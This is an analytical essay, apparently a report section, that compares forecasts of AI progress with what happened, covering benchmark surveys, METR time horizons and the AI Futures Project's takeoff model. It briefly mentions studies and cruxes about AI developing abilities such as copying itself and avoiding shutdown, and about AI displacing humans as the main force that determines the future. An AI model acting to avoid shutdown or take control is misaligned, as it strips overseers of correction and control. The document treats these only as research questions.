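| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognise images that someone has altered to mislead it | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

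The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise by about six points, but it rose by 43. They had predicted a score just over 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly bold, yet AI came within a few points of it three years early. The results on both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tail of the forecasts, meaning the forecasters had considered such high scores very unlikely.

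These misses were partly due to Hypermind's software, which limited how much uncertainty a forecaster could express. Eli Lifland, a participant who is now at the AI Futures Project, later estimated a 40% chance that looser limits would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a forecast without such limits. Samotsvety gave only about a 25% chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even by 2026.

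Google happened to publish the 50.3% result on the day the forecasts closed, so the forecasters would have looked considerably better if the deadline had been one day earlier. But forecasts whose accuracy depended on a single day still left too little room for rapid progress.

Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and graded them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result at the 66th, so both were close to what he expected. The Metaculus forecasters did slightly better. Hypermind's did well on MATH, but their MMLU forecast was far too low. Their median in July 2022 was 72.5%, although Steinhardt calculated that combining two published methods would already give 74.2%.

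His reasoning was less accurate than his numbers. Most of the sources of improvement he had listed for MATH did contribute, but he forgot that larger models would also train on more data. A forecaster can leave out a major cause and still get the score about right, which is one reason not to infer too much skill from two good forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues conclude from the two years that machine-learning researchers improved their calibration, while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin, because in the first year Steinhardt had no formal forecasts from them, only hallway conversations and his own published account of being surprised. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from asking people for numbers and offering them a small reward. When he ranked AI experts above superforecasters in 2023, the results for 2024 did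 not exist yet, so he also compared their 2024 forecasts with a newer Metaculus forecast.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger exercise from June to October 2022. It asked 169 people about AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and rewarded them for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Williams, in an article written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses the two numbers, almost certainly by mistake, since Williams also reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

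By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group had given to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
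| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups gave a very low probability to the Olympiad gold, which also decided Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet. The experts' Brier score for it was 0.84, and the other group's was 0.95. The experts did better on all four AI results, but they gave three of the four a probability of 25% or less.

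The same people expected too much of climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times as much. The participants were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected too little from software but too much from heavy equipment.

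Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to be statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

The typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions favoured these formulas because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

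#### How many tests are 38 questions?

The 38 questions amount to fewer than 38 independent tests, because one unexpected advance in language models can raise scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY together. A forecaster who did not foresee the advance would get all three questions wrong for the same reason.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the errors are correlated. If every pair of questions has the same correlation *ρ*, the average score over *n* questions is about as informative as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. With 38 questions and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about eight. Real correlations vary between pairs, because the Olympiad question is closely related to the MATH question and almost unrelated to the one about the price of hydrogen. If the four AI results alone had a correlation of 0.5, they would be equivalent to 1.6 independent questions.

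How strongly these results favour the experts on AI depends on whether the four are independent. If they were, dividing the experts' probability for each result by the superforecasters' and multiplying the four ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four were signs of a single event, the evidence would be no stronger than a typical one of those ratios, about 2.8 to 1. The true figure is somewhere in between, so the experts have an advantage on AI, but one much smaller than 65 to 1.

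### The AI Digest survey for 2025

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress during the year. The research organisation Epoch AI counted 421 participants, mostly recruited through social media and the site's newsletter. Almost three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so they expected much faster progress than the researchers in AI Impacts' surveys.

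Participants could also add a range that they were 80% sure would contain the actual result. Over many unrelated questions, about 80% of a well-calibrated group's ranges should contain the actual result.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; strong human solution = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
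| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

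The OSWorld percentage in the last column probably refers to an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later revised.

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, but the FrontierMath median was accurate partly by chance. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 24% on FrontierMath, up from the previous best of 2%. The median forecast among people who answered before the announcement was well below the final result, and the median among those who answered afterwards was somewhat above it. The combined median therefore depended on how many people were in each group.

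Epoch AI thought faulty problems were unlikely to have held down scores on SWE-bench Verified, since earlier checks suggested that only 5 to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's audit later found flaws that could limit a fair score to about 84%, so a forecast of 88% may have missed mainly because it misjudged the test. Epoch AI also notes that the many models in its own runs had together solved 87% of the problems at least once, though they may have memorised some of the answers.

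Forecasts for Cybench, by contrast, were too low. Some participants wrongly expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because skill at cyberattacks invites scrutiny. Others thought the tasks looked hard, so they didn't extrapolate from the existing trend.

The largest error was in revenue. The survey caused part of it by giving a starting value based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. A better figure for the end of that year was $6.4 billion, and many participants expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the better figure gives $19.2 billion, far short of the actual $30.4 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, predicted about $17 billion. She reviewed her forecasts on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and found that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

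Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk levels of its models in four areas. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three levels, which gives these medians an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time would have scored. The fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed the category.

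#### Forecasters who expected faster progress

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and its abilities then increase abruptly. The group's staff took part in AI Digest's survey, and their results give some evidence of whether people who expect such rapid change also forecast the near future accurately. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Jonas Vollmer came 10th, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st among 413 ranked participants. These results are strong, but they cover only the staff who agreed to publish their names.

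All three did worst on a question where they expected too much progress. This was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo. They did especially well on Cybench, where AI improved faster than most participants expected, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than most expected. Overall, they forecast better than most participants, but they overestimated progress in research and programming, the abilities that *AI 2027* depends on most.

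The final RE-Bench score may understate the progress AI had made by the deadline, which makes it weaker evidence that forecasters were overconfident. The score came from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks that other models released before the deadline might have scored higher if tested.

### Milestones from the 2016 and 2022 surveys

AI Impacts also asked researchers in its surveys when AI would reach 32 narrower milestones, from folding laundry to writing a best-selling novel. *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's 2023 article in *Asterisk*, compared the median predicted dates with what had happened. The table gives a selection, with more recent evidence for three milestones.

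| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer easily googled factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | Mid-2026 | 2022 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
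| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Build a 3D model of a scene from a video | 2026 | 2027 | 2021, disputed |
| Transcribe accented speech as well as a person | 2026 | 2027 | 2022, disputed |
| Play a random game like a novice after ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | 2026, disputed |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Probably by 2026 |
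| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, disputed |
| Beat the best players at *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | Mid-2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

Alexander counted six milestones that AI reached earlier than the 2016 respondents expected and six that it reached later, though the dates in his full table show eight late ones. Only *Angry Birds* fell outside the respondents' 90% range. He judged their forecasts "just right".

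The 2022 survey used the same wording, but its forecasts were much less accurate. AI reached nine of the milestones, all before the dates respondents gave, and eight so early that respondents had given them less than a 10% chance of happening by then. AI had already reached three of the nine before the survey. Respondents may have found it odd to be asked about those and assumed they had misunderstood the question. That doesn't explain the errors on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which respondents expected the milestones was also barely correlated (0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which AI reached them.

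Some entries depend on the grader's judgment. Alexander marks the video and speech milestones as reached when he grades the 2016 survey, but as unreached when he grades the 2022 one. For new games, the best evidence is that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. But those small puzzle games are far from a random sample of all computer games.

The mathematical milestones have changed most since 2023. In *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra reports that AI agents had answered more than a dozen open research questions, with proofs or counterexamples that software had checked. Several AI systems also scored 42 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, so AI can probably match the best Putnam students too.

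Cotra predicted that AI would not write a publishable paper in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference during 2026. She now considers that prediction beaten "in spirit", but critics reply that AI still explains its results too poorly to write the paper. AI Impacts asked about proving theorems, so poor writing matters less for its milestone. It is still unclear whether the questions AI solved were hard enough for a top journal, and to what extent people chose them.

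If both mathematical milestones count, the 2016 respondents predicted one about 25 years too late and the other about 40 years too late. These errors are far larger than any Alexander could have seen in 2023, and they change his verdict. The respondents did well on milestones they expected within about ten years, but very badly on the two in mathematics they expected to be decades away.

Alexander also doubts that the accurate dates showed much foresight. In both surveys, respondents tended to give similar waiting times for tasks that sounded similarly hard. Someone who always answers "about seven years" would be right in 2016 about an event that happens in 2023, but wrong if they gave the same answer in 2022. Between 2016 and 2022, the median milestone's date moved three years later. It would have moved six years if respondents had repeated the same waiting times, and not at all if they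 had kept to the same dates.

### Forecasts for the end of 2026

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel to forecast the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among members of the public.

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, which exceeded the public's forecast. The experts' forecast would be right if the record rose by only about 10% more in the remaining seven and a half months, but it had just more than doubled in less than three weeks. Both forecasts therefore look too low, although METR has too few long tasks to measure further gains easily.

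Cotra made a similar error with the 50% horizon. In January, when the longest published figure was 4 hours and 49 minutes, she forecast 24 hours for the end of the year. By early March she thought this was clearly too low.

Her predictions for 2026 covered ten tasks from five fields, including the birthday party and the wedding. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier tasks and about a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones, so she expected it to manage roughly four easier tasks and one harder one. By mid-August she counted *Pokémon* and the hardest Olympiad problem as done and a simple visual novel as probably done. Of the harder tasks, only the mathematics paper was arguably done. The count was already close to what she had expected for the whole year, with more than four months left, and she judged that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than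 she had predicted.

AI progress was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, slightly ahead in games, and roughly on track in logistics and video. Companies advertised AI products as able to make the kind of film she had described, but the best examples her AI assistants could find were simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. In *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released that year, an AI with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one.

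### Whether the errors share a direction

AI is often said to beat expectations on tests and disappoint in the real world. The first claim holds for mathematics, where Steinhardt's forecasters, both groups in the 2022 tournament, the researchers in 2016 and Cotra in 2026 all expected too little progress. Forecasts for other tests have a more mixed record, and AI fell short of them on image recognition and SWE-bench Verified.

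The second half has less support. Laundry folding came later than the 2016 respondents expected, but very few scored forecasts concern physical tasks, and Alexander's 2023 grades are too old to show what robots can do now. Revenue directly contradicts the claim that real-world effects disappoint. Even a group that expected HLMI by 2030 underestimated AI revenue in 2025 by almost half. Revenue doesn't measure how much work AI does well, but it shows that people used and paid for AI much sooner than forecasters expected.

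The annual State of AI Report (2026) also compares accuracy by subject. Of its 69 yearly predictions that have come due, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. The breakdown by subject covers only the 59 predictions from the 2018 to 2024 reports. Counting a partial hit as half, those predictions scored 75% on the AI industry's products and behaviour and 63% on research, but 44% on hardware and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. The report grades its own predictions, and some categories contain only four. It says its misses were more often wrong about timing than direction. In 2023, for example, it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training one model within a year, and this happened after the deadline.

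Accuracy also depends on the kind of forecaster, though this effect is hard to separate from that of the kind of question. Generalists made most of the forecasts that were far too low in 2021 and 2022. The people whose benchmark forecasts were close in 2025 mostly worked on AI or had studied it, and expected rapid progress. Forecasters may have learned from their earlier mistakes, or the later survey may have reached different people. To find out which, researchers would need to ask the same people similar questions over several years.

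AI questions may also be harder to forecast than others. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple rule based on past frequencies by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on AI questions. But the smaller margin may arise because people who write AI questions choose ones whose answers are less obvious.

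### Short-range accuracy and views about 2050

The two studies that have looked for a link between forecasters' short-range accuracy and their long-run views found none. Such a link would have helped readers decide whom to believe about 2050. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had a correlation close to zero with participants' views on catastrophic risks by 2100. This evidence is indirect, because those views concern danger, not when AI will gain an ability.

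The AI Digest survey provides more relevant evidence. Participants who expected HLMI after 2030 scored an average of 0.059 on the five benchmarks, and those who expected it by 2030 scored −0.014. Individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally skilled, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 39% of the time. The result therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's date, though five related benchmarks in a single year can't reveal a small difference in skill.

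A person can forecast next year's test scores well and still be wrong about how much those scores have to do with replacing human workers. The AI Futures Project noted that the participants' median date for HLMI was 2030 and that their benchmark forecasts were about right, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But participants with later dates were also accurate, and by the same reasoning their accuracy would suggest that HLMI is on track for a later date.

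A good forecasting record also doesn't necessarily last. In early 2022, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 would have seemed excellent people to ask about the next few years, but forecasts from the survey that summer were badly wrong within months. Few individuals answered both surveys, but the comparison still matters because most people who cite such surveys are relying on AI researchers as a group.

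The superforecasters have changed position too. In 2022 they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. In the institute's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median year for AGI was slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2028, while the experts expected it two years later. The members and the questions differ, but the assumption that superforecasters expect slower AI progress than experts is out of date.

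A short-range record is more useful for deciding whom to ignore. In the 2022 tournament, the public comparison group did so much worse than the participants that giving its forecasts equal weight would be strange, and the median of many forecasts was clearly better than a typical individual's. But forecasters who aren't ruled out this way still disagree about the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially change either side's views.

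The tournament's next questions come due in 2030 and will test the participants over eight years instead of two or three. The question about Bostrom will be especially informative if he affirms that AGI exists, which would favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, the result will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1, which is almost no evidence.

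## Why informed forecasters reach different dates

People who predict AI's test scores a year ahead about equally well can still give dates for human-level AI that are decades apart. Differences in question wording explain part of the gap, but forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In several studies, researchers have asked forecasters to work out why they disagree. The models behind the earliest dates also help explain the disagreement, because anyone can change one assumption at a time and see how far the date moves.

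### Forecasters who worked on their disagreement

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about how dangerous AI is, in April and May 2023. All eleven members of the "concerned" group were specialists, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

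The participants' main job was to find cruxes, questions whose answers would change a forecaster's view on the larger dispute. Most of these had to resolve by 2030. The best crux for bringing the two sides closer was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of participants by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many other AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux.

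To see why the figure is so small, suppose an optimist gives human-level AI by 2050 a 60% chance and a doubter gives it 20%. Both consider whether AI will be able to run month-long research projects by 2030.

| | Chance that AI can run the projects by 2030 | View on 2050 if it can | View on 2050 if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Doubter | 20% | 60% | 10% |

Whatever happens by 2030, the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10, because the two disagree about what will happen by then but would draw similar conclusions from the result. If both instead gave the projects a 50% chance of success, the optimist might move to 75% after success or 45% after failure, and the doubter to 35% or 5%. They would still be 40 points apart in either case.

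The participants' best cruxes were closer to the second case. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that if a single question could settle a disagreement between people, they would probably disagree less already.

The groups hardly differed on whether AI would become very capable this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. They differed far more on when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines the future, which is a question about power rather than ability. The sceptics' median forecast was 2450, and the concerned group's was 2045. Some sceptics argued that physical abilities would matter as well as cognitive ones, and that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people.

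Forecasters who agree about 2100 can also disagree about 2050. Someone who in 2023 gave a capability a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and thought the yearly chance was constant, would give it about a 55% chance of arriving by 2050. Someone who gave the same 90% but thought it was unlikely to arrive before 2070 could give it almost no chance by 2050.

#### A better crux for AI research

In 2025 METR and the institute ran a pilot survey of ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting. Participants were asked about "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and new algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute quadruples. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period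 before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. Assuming tests showed that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. That assumption closed about four-fifths of the gap, nearly all of it because the superforecasters raised their estimates. High scores on RE-Bench, whose research tasks take people about a day, would have changed either group's estimates little, because many participants already expected such scores by 2027.

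Both the experts and the superforecasters thought a threefold acceleration by 2029 was unlikely, even if AI beat human researchers at month-long projects. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought the acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

These results come from very few people. Only one of the eight experts had a doctorate in computer science, and on several questions the participants' answers differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR treats the findings as suggestive, but they do include a test that both sides would take seriously, which the larger project on risk mostly failed to find.

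#### Doubt within people and disagreement between them

On questions where panel members could express uncertainty, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributed 49% of the total variation in forecasts to uncertainty within each forecaster and 51% to disagreement between forecasters.

Both kinds appear in the answers. The median expert forecast that AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030, but gave a 25% chance that the figure would be below 9%. A quarter of the experts thought that most revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

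If "variation" here means statistical variance, the total is the average variance within each person's forecast plus the variance of the individual means. If everyone adopted the average mean but remained as uncertain as before, the variance would fall by 51%. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as the forecast, would fall by only 30% (1 − √0.49), so most of the spread would remain even if the disagreement ended completely. The panel's questions mostly concern 2030 and 2040, and the split may be different for 2050.

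Profession explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists on the panel gave similar forecasts, and the differences between the groups were rarely statistically significant.

The reasons people gave in the two smaller studies are more revealing. A pilot participant who expected high scores on RE-Bench called superhuman coding "essentially the baseline scenario", barring broad disruption. Another also expected high scores, but warned that developers train for known tests and that the skill may not transfer. A third thought faster research depends on novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench hardly measures.

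In the larger project, the sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group was more willing to rely on them, so a new test result might not change the underlying disagreement.

### How a trend becomes a date

Many early dates come from extending a measured trend until it reaches a level the forecaster considers important. METR's time horizon is the easiest trend to work with. If the horizon is now *h* and the target is *H*, reaching the target takes log₂(*H*/*h*) doublings, and the wait is that number times the doubling time.

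One possible target is a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. By spring 2026 the best model had a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and about 3.1 hours at 80%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 89 days each | Wait at 196 days each |
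|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, 50% success | 7.0 | 1.7 years | 3.7 years |
| 3.1 hours, 80% success | 9.3 | 2.3 years | 5.0 years |

The resulting dates run from late 2027 to spring 2031. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so these dates illustrate how much each assumption matters and are not a forecast. Choosing the slower rate adds two or three years, and requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds about one.

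Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined, including METR's horizon. The best fit was two separate straight lines, with the steeper one after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique may have raised the rate once, in which case the steeper line is no reason to expect further acceleration.

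An older extrapolation already looks slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the horizon would double every 170 days and projected that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% success in four years. If a month is 167 working hours, that implies a starting horizon of about 26 minutes. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, which was nearly three doublings higher, although the assumed rate allowed fewer than two in the intervening nine months.

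Suppose instead that somebody expects AI to manage year-long tasks only in 2050. Seven doublings would then take 24 years, or about 3.4 years each, which is about six times as long as METR's 196 days. No dispute about how to measure the recent rate is that large. A forecaster who expects 2050 has to believe that the trend will slow sharply, or that the tasks METR measures are a poor guide to the job.

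#### Do the measured tasks stand for the job?

Naam thinks benchmarks are a very poor guide to how AI performs in real work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own research work, he estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% success at OpenAI, and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his figure for Google.

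A lower starting point alone doesn't delay the date much. Growing from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes 12.9 doublings, which would take 3.1 years at 89 days per doubling or 6.9 years at 196 days. But Naam also argues that the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. The real-work horizon would reach 2,000 hours around 2039 if it doubled every year, or around 2052 if it doubled every two years.

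Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a very different estimate of the same gap. It finds horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies only two or three times shorter than on METR's tests, and no sign that the gap is growing rapidly. On large programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check, AI's horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's tests, whereas Redwood had expected it to be about four times longer.

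The two estimates may differ partly because they base task lengths on people with different expertise. METR times generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. A task that takes the programmer five hours could take the expert half an hour. A few months of company data is also a short period from which to estimate a rate. For 2050, it matters much more whether the gap between tests and real work keeps growing than how large it is now.

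### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project's model extends a trend and also includes a feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research and the research produces better AI, which speeds up research further.

The first stage ends with an "automated coder", AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than give up AI for coding. In August 2026 the project explained this stage with a simple calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain over normal speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂19, or about 4.2, doublings. At five months each, they would take 21 months, and the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028. If each doubling took ten months, the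 automated coder would arrive in early 2030.

The full model lets the pace change as AI takes over more of the work. It also includes the supply of computing power and the time needed to retrain models with new algorithms. To become a superhuman AI researcher, AI needs both coding skill and "research taste", which means good judgement about which ideas and experiments to pursue.

The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*. A major reason was that it predicted a smaller speedup in research from AI before coding was fully automated. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to Zvi, Lifland said in November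 that his median for a superhuman AI researcher had moved from about 2030 to 2027.

#### What METR found at Anthropic

The main cause of the November change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They put progress since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

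Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Attributing 80% of the extra speed to AI gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor of at least 1.7 in November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model. In 2025, the dates had moved later because of the assumption that AI would add little speed before it could do all the coding. That assumption now looked wrong.

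They responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures in which the factor was 1.7 in November 2026. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median was later when they also required a factor of 1.2 in May, because that implies slower growth than in most of the fast futures. Simpler methods gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extended the recent rate of progress with no further acceleration and still gave a date before the end of 2027.

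Selecting simulations in this way assumes that the 1.7 is correct, but an unexpected measurement may be wrong. Suppose that, before the measurement, there was a 4% chance that the true factor was at least 1.7, and that METR would report such a factor 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were not. The chance that the result is true is then 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%, so a forecaster who fully trusted the August model should still have doubted the result. Lifland and colleagues evidently trust METR's evidence more than their old model. That is reasonable if the model was missing something, but they call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

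METR's own results allow for a smaller effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. If AI again gets 80% of the credit, 1.4 would imply a factor of only 1.3. METR says the lower figure could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

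Experts also disagree about how much of the acceleration AI caused. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They could both be right if the money was spent on staff, data or experiments instead of larger training runs.

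If there were still no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028, after two years of unrestricted development, that would be strong evidence against the project's forecast. But several leading companies have supported a call to slow down, and the forecast would no longer apply if development slowed substantially. Earlier evidence against it would come if METR repeated its assessment in 2027 and found that AI's contribution was no larger than in 2026, even though the company was still training at full speed.

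### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish progress in AI methods from building products, which is slower, and from adopting those products, which is slower still. Much of their case is therefore about how AI will be used rather than what it will be able to do. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion, which do concern ability, have already been partly tested.

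Part of their argument does concern ability. Where mistakes are costly, ability can't get far ahead of use, because developers can't learn everything they need in a laboratory. They have to release a system cautiously, see how it fails in real conditions, correct it and then release it more widely. Self-driving cars took many years to improve in this way.

Even if AI progress doesn't halt in general, some capabilities could arrive late because learning them takes slow or risky practice in the real world. A robot plumber might need years of supervised work in old houses, however capable its maker's language models are. The argument is much weaker for mathematics or programming, where software can check millions of attempts and a failed attempt harms nobody. AI research falls somewhere between plumbing and programming, since programs are easy to test but a research direction may take months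 to prove useful.

If a robot with little practice outside simulation worked in ordinary homes as reliably as a trained tradesperson from its first month, that would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In office work, the equivalent would be AI that took over a job where mistakes have serious consequences, such as managing a hospital's drug orders, without a long period of supervised use.

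Sarma and colleagues also suggest that people who forecast late dates should reconsider if AI completes several-week software projects on its own, or if more than half of AI research is substantially automated. AI has arguably done the first already, on projects where the result is easy to check. People who expect slow progress can fairly reply that they would expect AI to succeed first on such projects.

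### Shortages of computing power and data

Other forecasters accept that current methods work but expect the inputs to run short. Developers can't keep multiplying their spending on chips and power stations every few years indefinitely. In its 2025 extrapolation, Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to start slowing after about four years, around the time its trend had AI completing month-long tasks.

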